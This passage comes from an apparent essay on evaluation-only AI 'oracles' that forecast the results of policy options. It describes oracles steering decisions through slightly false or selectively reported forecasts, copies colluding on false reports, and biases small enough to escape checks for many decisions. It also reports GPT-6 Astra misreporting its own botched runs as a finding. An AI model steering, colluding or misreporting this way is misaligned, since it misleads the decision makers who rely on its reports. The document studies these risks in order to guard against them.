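Suppose both oracles understate A at 0.2, so the decision maker chooses B and each oracle scores zero. If one switches to the honest 0.5, the decision maker chooses A. The honest oracle's log score then averages −0.693 and the other's −0.916, which puts the honest one 0.223 ahead. Suppose instead that one oracle overstates B at 0.6 and the decision maker chooses B. An oracle that honestly reports 0.25 gains 0.253 at its rival's expense. Whenever a false forecast leads to the wrong choice, at least one oracle can do better by telling the truth. In every equilibrium, meaning a set of reports where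 no oracle can do better by changing only its own, the decision maker chooses the best option and the forecasts for that option are honest.

The oracles are less certain to be honest about rejected options. They gain nothing by misreporting those forecasts, but they also have no strict incentive to be honest, except that a very inaccurate forecast gives the rival a reason to get that option chosen. If the decision maker picks at random among a few good options, honesty becomes strictly better for all of those, and the decision maker never has to risk an option they would refuse. Hudson also proves that any symmetric score that achieves the main result must have this competitive form, so developers are unlikely to choose it by accident.

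Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight options, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities. Hudson deliberately rewarded the forecasting model during training for influencing the simulated decision maker's choice. With ordinary scoring, the model became very accurate about the chosen options, but its accuracy across all options rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, accuracy and results both kept rising. In a second experiment, Hudson began with a model that had already learned to steer the choice. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from that model reduced the steering faster and further than removing the reward for it. The experiments show that training can produce steering when steering is directly rewarded,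 but they didn't measure how often ordinary training would produce it.

The proof assumes that all the oracles have the true probabilities, and the guarantee can fail if one has better estimates than another. Suppose both oracles correctly forecast 48% for the voucher, but for the workplace nurses the first oracle's estimate is the correct 46%, while the second's is 40%. If the first oracle reports 48.1% for the nurses, the city chooses them. The first oracle is then off by 2.1 points and the second by 6, so their squared errors are 4.4 and 36. The first oracle beats the second by 31.6, and the city gets 2 points less coverage than it would have with the voucher. Using two copies of the same model should make such differences in their estimates smaller.

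But copies may find it easier to collude. If both give the same false forecast, both score zero, just as they would if both were honest. An oracle that only maximizes its score would abandon the false forecast to gain the 0.223, but two copies with a shared goal of their own might not. Arguably, training rewards whichever copy abandons it, so collusion would have to survive many rounds of training.

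In an online exchange about an early version of the proposal, Oesterheld questioned whether the oracles needed to compete. He pointed out that if two oracles have the same knowledge, one could recommend an option and earn a share of the resulting utility, while the other forecasts that option's results for an ordinary accuracy score. This would work even if their beliefs differed. Hudson's side answered that competition doesn't require anyone to specify a utility function. Oesterheld replied that nobody has to write one in advance, because the decision maker can rate the outcome that occurs. He thought comparing whole probability distributions would be harder and would give oracles more opportunity to make a bad option look good. Hudson's side thought it safer for people to see the likely results and choose for themselves.

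One advantage of competition that came up in the exchange is that it can work for people who don't simply maximise expected utility, such as a department that rejects any option with more than a 5% chance of a scandal. Competition also suits the evaluation-only design better than rewarding results does, because the department wants forecasts of several outcomes and intends to weigh them itself. But rewarding accuracy doesn't address Oesterheld's worry about appearances.

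### Steering with true forecasts

An oracle can steer by choosing what to mention. Suppose the city has narrowed its choice to the voucher and the nurses, and that all of these invented forecasts are honest:

| Outcome | Voucher | Workplace nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Adults vaccinated | 48% | 46% |
| People over 65 vaccinated | 70% | 64% |
| Nurse hours taken from clinics | 500 | 9,000 |
| Cost | $1.9 million | $1.1 million |
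| Residents who expect payment next year | 30% | 5% |
| Working days lost to flu | 21,000 | 18,000 |

The voucher does better on the first three outcomes and the nurses on the last three. If the oracle reports only two of the six outcomes, it has 15 pairs to choose from. Three pairs make the voucher look better on both, three do the same for the nurses, and nine are mixed. The oracle can therefore make either option look better without reporting a false number, and a score for accuracy would not reveal the steering.

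A speaker that has to reveal everything it finds can still steer a decision if it can choose what to look for. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the full result.

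A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor gets more convictions with one that, among 100 defendants, points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Each of these 60 defendants is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts them all, even though she knows how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation. She is right in 70 of the 100 cases, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation.

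A prosecutor acting as an oracle would forecast a 50% chance of guilt for 60 defendants and 0% for the other 40. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, since half of the first group and none of the second are guilty, so a city that checked only calibration would find nothing wrong. Under a proper scoring rule, the forecasts would have an average squared error of 0.15, compared with zero for a perfect investigation, but the city would have to know that better forecasts were possible to see a problem. An oracle that does its own research could have similar freedom if, for example, it studied the voucher's weaknesses closely and barely looked into the nurses'.

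### What silence reveals

A sceptical listener can sometimes force a speaker to reveal everything. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out the argument separately in 1981. Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 10, with each number equally likely. The seller can prove the quality or stay silent, but can't lie. If buyers assumed that silent sellers had average quality, 5.5, every seller with a 6 or more would speak up. Silence would then suggest a quality between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would speak up too. This continues until only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain by speaking. Similarly, if the city knows the oracle could forecast the voucher's cost, and the oracle leaves it out, the city can assume the cost is high.

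The argument depends on buyers knowing that the seller has something to reveal. Suppose that half of sellers have no proof of quality. A silent seller may then have no proof, so buyers should expect a quality of about 4.6 from a seller who stays silent. Sellers who could prove a quality of 4 or less therefore do better by staying silent, even when buyers reason carefully.

With an oracle, the listener may not know what is missing. If nobody in the department has wondered whether residents will expect payment next year, nobody will notice that the oracle didn't mention it. Even an honest oracle has to leave out almost all of an option's consequences. The city may also not know which option the oracle favours, if any. Silence about the voucher's side effects would be a bad sign if the oracle favours the voucher, but not if it favours the nurses.

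In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) imagines a salesman whose chart shows that one model of furnace has a low lifetime cost. A wary customer would ask what a chart of the other models would show, but only if they knew that other models existed.

Selecting what to tell people isn't always harmful. A department worried about its budget, for example, would probably want to hear about costs first. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (*Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, 2019) study firms and political campaigners who learn about people's preferences and then decide what to tell them. Both the senders and the people they inform can benefit. The results depend partly on how much the senders compete and whether people are wary of them collecting personal data. Experiments are needed to measure how far a one-sided selection misleads real people.

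### Why an oracle would steer

The incentives from scoring matter only if the oracle comes to respond to them. Hudson describes several ways this could happen. A model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score, or start doing so once people act on its forecasts, even if it learned only from past data. Competition between suppliers could have the same effect. If cities renewed their contracts with whichever company's oracle had been most accurate about the chosen options, they would favour oracles that steered towards predictable options, even if no developer had intended it.

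Rubi and Johannes explain that past data can't rule this out because the oracle's forecasts never affected the results in that data. An oracle that ignores its influence can therefore perform as well in training as one that would exploit it. They consider an oracle that ignores all its effects ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default. Scoring could also encourage selective reporting. If an oracle could choose which outcomes to forecast and was graded on its average accuracy, it would score higher by forecasting nurse hours and leaving out what residents will expect next year, which is harder to predict.

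An oracle might also acquire a goal in training that gives it a reason unrelated to its score to care which option is chosen. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) analyses the same problem with human forecasters. In its example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely enough to justify renting a banquet hall, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the chance of rain is 40% or more, and the forecaster believes it is 35%. Reporting 41% raises the forecaster's expected squared error by only 0.0036, so even a slight interest in the hall is enough to outweigh the penalty.

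Boutilier would compensate the forecaster for whatever they lose by being honest, which requires knowing what they want. If the mayor knows this only roughly, the method can still limit the misreporting and the resulting harm, and steeper penalties near the 40% threshold make those limits tighter. But if an AI system acquired a goal that nobody intended, nobody would know what to compensate it for. The other scoring remedies would be weak too, since they depend on the oracle caring about its score.

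Comparing forecasts with results might not expose such an oracle quickly. To get the nurses chosen, it would only have to raise their forecast from 46% to just over 48%. If results usually vary by 4 points around an unbiased forecast, the city would need about 15 such decisions to distinguish the bias from bad luck. The optimizer's curse can also make results fall short of forecasts without any steering.

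Finally, an oracle might steer the choice without any incentive or goal. If it learned from public health reports that cover uptake and cost in detail but rarely mention what residents will expect in later years, its forecasts would probably have the same gap. Scoring the oracle better for honesty would not help, because it would already be honest. The same omission is likely to recur in every decision, so people could find it by comparing many answers with a broad list of outcomes.

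### Asking the same questions about every option

A simple defence is for the city to list the outcomes before seeing any forecasts and require a figure for each one under every option, as official budget estimates give a cost for each proposal. With the six outcomes in the table, the oracle would have to report all six for both the voucher and the nurses, in an order that people had set. It could not report only the three that favour the voucher, or skip the ones that are hard to predict. A missing figure would be obvious, and the city could treat it with suspicion.

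This removes most of the oracle's control over emphasis, whatever the reason for that emphasis, but it does not prevent false figures and gives the oracle more figures it could falsify. Five options with six outcomes each require 30 forecasts. If all were whole percentages, they could carry about 200 bits of information, compared with 33 for the original five forecasts. Some figures, such as what residents will expect next year, are also harder to check than a count of vaccinations.

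The list can only contain outcomes that someone thought of. A department that overlooks the effect on next year's expectations will get accurate forecasts for everything on its list and still miss that effect. Average figures can also hide rare disasters, unless the list includes the chance of a very bad result. People can also use the list to steer the choice. An official who favours the voucher could include vaccination rates for all adults, for people over 65 and for people over 75, making one advantage look like three.

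The department could ask the oracle to name important outcomes missing from the list, then add each one as a row and ask for a forecast under every option. If the oracle mentioned the nurse hours that workplace visits would take from clinics, it would also have to estimate the hours needed for the voucher, the letter and the other options. The oracle could still suggest only outcomes on which the voucher does best, so it would help to let staff who favour different options add rows too.

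## Studies of the options people overlook

The city's list of options and its list of outcomes can contain only what somebody thought of. Since about 1980, researchers have been measuring how much people leave out of such lists. *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) reports five studies of decisions that mattered to the participants personally. In the first, people named fewer than half of their options, and the ones they missed were on average as good as the ones they named. This result applies to decisions where the good options aren't all obvious. Someone choosing between two job offers would probably name a larger share of the options.

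For someone using an oracle, the quality of the missed options matters more than their number. If people forgot mainly weak options, a short list would lose almost nothing. But if forgetting is unrelated to quality, someone who names fewer than half the options will miss the best one more than half the time.

Missing the best option can matter little, because the second best may be nearly as good. *An evaluation of human act generation performance* (Gettys, Pliske and colleagues, 1987) was an early attempt to estimate the loss from actions people fail to think of. For the city, the selection formula gives a rough estimate. If ten proposals were worth considering and the department thought of a random five, it would lose 0.8 points of coverage with r = 0.7, and 1.1 points with a perfect oracle. However, two groups of options can have the same average and very different best members. If the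 forgotten five include something like the appointment scheme, at 55%, the department loses about 6.5 points even with a perfect oracle.

*Ability and Expertise in Act Generation* reviews experiments in which college students worked on realistic problems and rarely came up with all the actions worth considering. Laziness doesn't seem to explain the omissions. When researchers offered students substantial payments in a 1982 experiment, the students produced neither more nor better actions.

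People may overlook options partly because they judge them while still coming up with them. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, point out that nobody looking for something to do lists every possibility, such as standing on their head or buying eight cans of tomatoes. Someone in the health department might think of booking every adult an appointment, decide within a second that residents would hate it, and never write it down. The oracle would then be unable to correct that judgement. Asking staff to write down the ideas they have dismissed would be an easy precaution.

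People also tend to settle on a general approach before considering details. In an example from Kalis and colleagues, someone planning a holiday chooses between camping, a cruise and a cottage, and only then asks which country the cottage should be in. Similarly, a department that has settled on reminders will compare texts, letters and phone calls, and may never reconsider whether reminders were the right approach.

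### How researchers count what is missing

Researchers can count forgotten items only by comparing people's lists with a longer one, usually called a master list. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) describe the procedure in detail in *Generating Objectives*. They studied objectives, the things a person wants from a decision, but the method works the same way for options.

In the first study, 62 MBA students imagined that they were still choosing a business school and wrote down every objective that mattered to them. They then saw a master list of 28 objectives, ticked the relevant ones, and marked which of these matched something they had already written. Finally, they ranked their top ten.

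On average, the students ticked 13.6 objectives as relevant. Only 6.0 of these matched their own lists, so they had missed the other 7.6. One student in ten had missed the objective they ranked first, and 71% had missed at least one of their top five.

Students were also more likely to remember the objectives they ranked highest. On average, they had missed 1.4 of their top five (28%) and 2.6 of the next five (52%). Across all three studies, Bond and colleagues found that people left out nearly half of their relevant objectives and rated the missing ones almost as important as the ones they had written. The same pattern appeared when one of the researchers collected objectives from 12 executives at a large technology company. The city's table of outcomes could easily have gaps as large.

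The result depends on how researchers build the master list. Bond and colleagues built theirs by brainstorming, discussing the entries among themselves and talking to former MBA students. Ticking a box takes almost no effort, and an entry such as "personal growth potential" can look relevant to someone who would never have chosen a school on that basis. Some of the 7.6 missing objectives may therefore be things the students didn't much care about.

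The count also depends on how finely the researchers divide the list. If they had split "geographic location" into climate, housing costs and distance from family, a student who hadn't thought about location would have missed three objectives instead of one. The problem is worse with options, because researchers disagree about what counts as one. Kalis and colleagues found studies that treated different ways of throwing a basketball as separate options, and a study of police officers that counted the statement "I think the suspect has a gun" as an option. The city could treat text messages as one option or as 22. A figure like "fewer than half" therefore depends on the list used, and percentages from different studies are hard to compare.

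A master list can also overstate the share of options that people think of, because it leaves out any option that neither the researchers nor their informants thought of. If the city compiled a master list from past and present staff, it might find that each person misses half of the entries, yet the list might still lack the appointment scheme.

These studies mostly measure how much one person misses compared with a group, which suggests that a group could recover much of the loss. If three people each independently thought of 45% of the options, together they would cover 83%. Three colleagues from one office would cover less, because the same obvious ideas would occur to all of them. The city would do better to ask a nurse, a pharmacist and someone who has never worked in public health, and to have them write their lists separately.

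### Prompting people with their own objectives

The best-supported remedy is to have people write down their objectives and use each one to think of more options. Siebert and Keeney tested versions of this in their other four studies and found that it increased the number and quality of the options people created.

In the city, the department would first write down its aims, which are to vaccinate more people, especially those over 65, without taking nurses from clinics, spending too much or teaching residents to expect payment. Staff would then consider each aim in turn. If they asked "What could we do that uses no nurse time?", they might think of giving pharmacists more of the work. If they asked "What would make this less effort for residents?", someone might think of the appointment scheme, which no one had suggested when asked for ideas in general.

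Siebert and Keeney report that the improvements were highly statistically significant, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't show how large the improvements were. By the selection formula, raising the average quality of the city's five options by 0.8 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation, would be worth as much as doubling the length of the list, so even a modest improvement would justify an afternoon of prompting.

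Siebert (2016), in *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?*, found that experience and prompting each improved the quality of people's options, and that prompting helped participants whatever their experience. Prompting worked partly by getting them to consider more objectives while they thought up options. In some decisions it could replace experience, which is useful because a department can start using prompts right away instead of waiting years for its staff to gain experience.

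The method's weakness is that people forget objectives as well as options. If nobody in the department thinks about the burden on residents, nobody will use it as a prompt. Collecting objectives from several people first would help. The department could then use the list both to prompt options and to choose the outcomes that the oracle must forecast for each option.

### What machines have found that people had not

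None of this shows which options everybody misses, because that requires a comparison with options that didn't come from people. A famous early example comes from the game of Go. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo won its second game against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move astonished professional commentators. The program's estimate was that a human player would choose that move about once in 10,000 times.

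On that estimate, the chance that at least one of five professionals, each suggesting a move independently, would have suggested move 37 was about 1 in 2,000. But a Go board has only 361 points, so anyone could have listed all the legal moves, a little over 300, and asked a good enough evaluator about each. An evaluation-only oracle would have found move 37 as long as people didn't first cut the list to moves that looked sensible.

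Minkyu Shin and colleagues later used a strong Go program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 (*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, 2023). The professionals' moves improved after programs became better than people. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and those new moves became more likely to be good. This fits the idea that people had been overlooking good options for decades. But Go programs both suggest moves and estimate the winning chances of moves that a player tries, so some of the improvement may have come from better evaluation alone.

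In mathematics nobody can list all the options. The minimum spanning tree problem is to find the cheapest way to connect a network, for example to join a group of towns with power lines. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, November 2026) gives a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had been looking for such a method for decades. Khanna, Putterman and Song credit the main ideas to an AI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and say that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

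Researchers could check the method once they had it, so the field had been missing the idea itself. An overlooked option can settle a famous question and still be only slightly better than the next best one. Here the practical gain is small because people already had deterministic methods that came very close to linear time and a randomised one that achieved linear time on average.

A result from October 2026 shows how a shared assumption can keep an option off everybody's list. In 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a long series of conditions, each involving three variables. The exponential-time hypothesis, from 1999, held that every method of solving 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers derived many other results from it, and somebody who accepts it has little reason to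 put "look for a faster method" on a list of research projects. OpenAI then proved the hypothesis false by giving a faster method, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports. Within days of the first proof, two researchers had posted simpler ones.

The AI can also have an idea that specialists would have been unlikely to try. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the reaction of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found that OpenAI's proof relied on a bizarre new way of encoding information, unlike the codes specialists knew. She still thought there might be a proof using a more natural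 code. A computer had checked OpenAI's proof, but almost nobody had understood it yet.

These cases come close to a direct test of what an evaluator can do without new ideas. A proof checker such as Lean is a nearly ideal evaluation-only oracle. A person submits a complete formal proof, and the program checks whether every step is valid. These problems stayed open even though mathematicians had proof checkers for decades.

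The comparison is a little unfair to the design, though, because a proof checker can judge only a finished argument. An oracle that could read a one-page sketch and estimate that it had a 30% chance of leading to a proof would save mathematicians years of work on dead ends. Moshkovitz herself imagines a future in which mathematics is heavenly for people with creative ideas, and AI helps them check those ideas and carry them out.

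### Research ideas before and after anyone tried them

The evidence looks different for ideas that take months of work to check. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for projects on language models and related software. They randomly assigned 19 participants an idea from a human expert and 24 an idea from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The participants didn't know which kind they had. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper, and could adjust details such as the dataset but not the central method.

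Other experts had already scored the written ideas. Then 58 new reviewers scored the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows the average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Measure | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
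| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before anyone tried them, but lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores. It is less certain that the human ideas ended up better. They were significantly better on everything in the table except novelty when each of the 181 reviews was treated as a separate observation. But none of the final differences was significant when the scores were averaged for each idea, which left only 43 observations.

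Most of the first scores predicted the final ones only weakly. The AI ideas that had sounded more exciting tended to end up less exciting. Without a better way to evaluate the ideas, a funder who relied on the first scores would have preferred the AI ideas and got projects that were no better than the human ones, and possibly worse.

This also makes GPT-4's lead over the business students less impressive, because nobody had made the products. If those ideas had gone through design and manufacture, the lead might have shrunk as it did in the research projects.

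The study has weaknesses. Its rules prevented participants from repairing a project's central method when they found a flaw, as people normally would. The participants with AI ideas also spent less time on them, 94 hours on average against 113. The averages describe a typical idea, but someone with a good oracle would care more about the best few.

The model is also more than two years old, but results from newer ones are still mixed. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper the agents hadn't seen. In the human technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of its gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. In this case, people found a good option that the agents missed, but the comparison covers only one human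 technique, and another might have suited the agents better.

The research group Epoch AI also grades models by hand on tasks from its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. A research direction, like the city's "Do more outreach", is too vague to count as an option. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the empty answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

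*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a similar result a month later with newer models. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would be a serious fault in an oracle judging a list that contained both.

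Selection probably explains part of why systems that settle famous problems in mathematics produce such ordinary research ideas. A collection of released proofs contains only the attempts that worked, and an AI system can make a great many attempts if a computer can reject the failures with little computation. Epoch graded the models' outputs without this kind of selection. A system that produces one brilliant idea and 999 poor ones is extremely valuable to someone who can pick out the brilliant one, but close to useless to anyone else.

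### Where the loss is likely to be large

The selection formula also implies that the city loses more by keeping its list short when its forecasts are better. Going from five options to 1,000 of the same average quality adds 4.4 points of coverage at r = 0.7, but would add only 1.2 points at r = 0.2.

A team that considers only its own ideas should therefore lose the most where there are too many options to list but people can check each one easily and reliably. Proofs and algorithms are the clearest examples, and chip design is probably another, at least where engineers can test a layout in simulation.

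The loss from an oracle proposing no options of its own should be small where people's list is already complete or nearly complete. A regulator deciding whether to approve a drug has few possible decisions, and a council choosing among three building contractors can only choose from those who applied. Even then, people can overlook an option, such as approving the drug for adults only. The loss should also be fairly small for problems that many cities have faced before, because a city department can copy options from other cities without an AI's help.

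The vaccination campaign is an intermediate case. Asking a wider range of people and prompting them with objectives could recover much of the loss from overlooked options. How much more an AI system's suggestions would add depends on how well anyone can predict their results, because testing even one takes a winter.

If this is right, limiting the AI to evaluation gives up the most in some of the fields where the limit is least needed. A false proof does little harm if a computer rejects it, so mathematicians can let a machine propose any proof. Medicine is a harder case. A laboratory can quickly test whether thousands of machine-designed molecules attach to a target in the body, and searching that many may well turn up a better drug than any chemist would have designed. But the test measures only attachment, and it would take years of trials to find out what else the chosen molecule does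 to patients.

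## Tests of AI forecasts of interventions that people designed

Researchers can test how well current AI models forecast the results of other people's proposals by giving a model the plan for an experiment and comparing its forecast with the actual result.

### Forecasts of registered trials

Economists often register a trial before they run it, describing the intervention, the participants and the outcomes they will measure. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave AI models these plans and asked them to forecast the effects. The interventions ranged from AI tutoring to online buddies for job seekers. All the results first appeared in 2026, after the models' training data ended, and the models had no web access while forecasting.

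An AI model wrote 14,103 questions from the plans for 39 papers, without seeing the papers. Most did not correspond to a single number in the results. After Vivalt removed poor matches and effects she could not convert to a common scale, 1,459 questions from 36 papers were left. For GPT-6 Astra, whose training data ran to the end of April 2026, she used only the 862 questions from the 21 papers released from May onwards.

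Errors are measured in standard deviations (SD) of each outcome, which puts them on a common scale. Astra's median error was 0.053 SD and its mean error was 0.098 SD. The table compares its average squared error with two simple benchmarks. The last column excludes error from chance variation in the trials, which Vivalt could calculate for 19 of the papers.

| Forecast | Squared error | Squared error without chance variation |
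|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| Always zero | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |

With 41% of adults vaccinated, one SD is about 49 percentage points, so Astra's median error would be 2.6 points of coverage and its mean error 4.8. The city's five forecasts differ by 5 points from best to worst, so errors of this size could easily rank the wrong proposal first. An error shared by all five forecasts would not change the ranking, for example if the oracle overestimated coverage by the same amount for every campaign.

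The last column also gives a rough estimate of the correlation r in the selection formula. Astra's error is 55% lower than the error from using the other papers' average as the forecast. For well-calibrated forecasts, this implies an r of about 0.74, close to the 0.7 assumed for the city, which came from forecasts of machine-learning experiments.

Newer models were only slightly better than older ones. On the same 21 papers, GPT-5.1 had a squared error of 0.030, and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 both had 0.023.

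A city without an oracle could average the results of earlier trials of the same kind of programme. Vivalt tried this on an older collection of studies, predicting each study's effect from the other studies of the same intervention and outcome, such as the effect of cash transfers on school enrolment. The squared error was 0.095, more than four times Astra's. But effects in the older collection were larger, and when she rescaled them to match the newer papers, the error fell to 0.035. Astra's remaining advantage was not statistically significant.

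### Calibration and large misses

Forecasts are well calibrated if the results match them on average, whether the forecast is high or low. Astra's came close, since the reported effect was 0.86 SD higher on average when the forecast was 1 SD higher. This suggests that Astra's forecasts already include most of the correction that Smith and Winkler recommend for the optimizer's curse. If the same slope held for the city's proposals, a forecast 7 points above the average would mean a result about 6 points above it.

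The models also gave a range for each effect that was meant to contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the six models contained it 75% to 83% of the time. GPT-5.1 was overconfident, and its ranges contained the result only 65% of the time. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors, so the city could put less trust in forecasts with wider ranges.

A few papers account for much of the total error, which is why the mean error is nearly twice the median. Leaving out any one paper gives Astra a squared error between 0.018 and 0.022, so no single paper determines the result. Overestimates are more dangerous for the city than underestimates, but the reported effects have a long tail of large benefits, so at least some of the errors were probably underestimates.

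Forecasts tended to be better for trials with longer plans, though this varied between models and types of registration. Trials with detailed plans may be easier to predict for other reasons. But if the detail itself helps, the health department could improve its forecasts by specifying which pharmacies would open, for how long, and with how many nurses.

Some plans included results from a pilot study, which might have made the forecasts too easy. In the group released from May onwards, three papers with pilot results supplied 611 of the 862 questions. Leaving them out hardly changed the comparison, because Vivalt gave every paper equal weight. Astra's squared error rose to 0.023, compared with 0.038 for the other papers' average.

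### Survey experiments

Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested a less direct method in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, published in Nature in 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and nearly 120,000 participants. They described imaginary participants to GPT-4, showed it what each group in the experiment had seen, and asked how those people would answer. Their forecast was the difference between the groups' simulated answers.

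GPT-4's forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalysed the data in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* and found a correlation of 0.81 for the 156 comparisons about which the original researchers had a hypothesis. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of a group of people. Memory of published results is unlikely to explain the correlation, which was also high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended. The economist Steve Bickley notes in a commentary on the study that combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone. The health department could likewise average the oracle's forecasts with its staff's.

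Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, which compare many interventions on the same outcome, as the study of 22 flu-shot messages did. Such comparisons are closer to what the city needs. GPT-4's forecasts correlated less strongly with the results than they had for the survey experiments, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did.

GPT-4's main fault was that it forecast effects about twice as large as the real ones. Shao and colleagues found that its original forecasts had a squared error only 10% lower than that of always forecasting zero. When they corrected for the overestimation by multiplying all the forecasts for each study by a single factor, estimated from the other studies, the error was 66% lower.

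Researchers often validate simulations by counting how many of their results match human results. Shao and colleagues counted a match when the data showed that the simulated and human results were within 0.2 SD of each other. GPT-4 matched in 58 of the 156 comparisons, but always forecasting zero would have matched in 72, because many real effects are small. Better evidence comes from the 16 comparisons where GPT-4 matched and a forecast of zero did not. A model that ignored the interventions would have had fewer than two such matches.

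Halving every forecast would not work for every model, because they make different errors. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate an experiment that told people how many Americans support fighting global warming. People's beliefs about what others think shifted by 0.351 SD in the real experiment but by only 0.065 SD in the simulation.

Simulations can also show effects where there are none. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 156 psychology and management experiments. AI models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But, depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A proposal that does nothing could therefore look promising.

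### Realistic answers and accurate effects

Researchers often judge a simulation by whether its answers look like real people's. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether that resemblance is evidence that the simulation accurately forecasts the effects of interventions. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 climate messages or exercises, or none. Three small, older models simulated each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and effort in a task that led to trees being planted.

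The simulated answers were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, slightly worse than two standard regression models at about 23. But the AI models' estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, twice as much as the regressions' estimates. Across countries, more realistic answers were only weakly associated with more accurate estimates of the effects (the correlation was 0.10).

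Making the answers more realistic could make the predicted effects less accurate. Li and Ji gave each model real answers from similar people as examples, which produced the most realistic answers of any prompt they tried. But it also increased the error in the predicted effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the predicted effect on tree planting rose from 8 points to 44.

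The models did worst on behaviour. Among real participants, belief in climate change was weakly correlated (0.11) with the effort they made to plant trees. In GPT-4o-mini's simulations the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 with a prompt that made the model reason from values to action. The model seemed to overstate how closely people's actions follow their opinions. A similar oracle might overrate a leaflet that convinces residents that flu shots are worthwhile but gets few of them to a clinic.

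Larger models may do better, and Vivalt's direct forecasts are generally more encouraging. If a supplier advertises an oracle by showing how realistically it imitates the city's residents, the department should still ask for evidence that it accurately predicts the effects of interventions.

### Why ranking matters more than size

An oracle can be wrong about the size of every effect and still identify the best option. Suppose vaccination coverage would be 41% without a campaign, and the table shows what each proposal would actually achieve. Oracle A doubles every gain, as GPT-4 tended to. Oracle B forecasts the same gain for every proposal, the usual gain from a vaccination campaign.

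| Proposal | True result | Oracle A | Oracle B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | 42.5% | 44% | 43% |
| Weekend clinics | 43% | 45% | 43% |
| Grocery voucher | 44.5% | 48% | 43% |
| Doctor's letter | 42% | 43% | 43% |
| Workplace nurses | 43.5% | 46% | 43% |

Using Oracle A's forecasts, the city chooses the voucher and reaches 44.5% coverage. Oracle B's forecasts are no more useful for choosing than a random pick, which would give 43.1% on average, even though their average error is 0.7 points and Oracle A's is 2.1. The selection formula is consistent with this, because doubling every forecast gain leaves r unchanged.

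The city needs an accurate forecast of the size of a campaign's effect when it decides whether to run one at all. In a city of 200,000 adults, Oracle A's forecast implies that a $1.9 million voucher scheme would cost about $136 per extra vaccination. The true figure would be $271. If the city were willing to pay at most $150 per extra vaccination, it would go ahead with a scheme it should reject.

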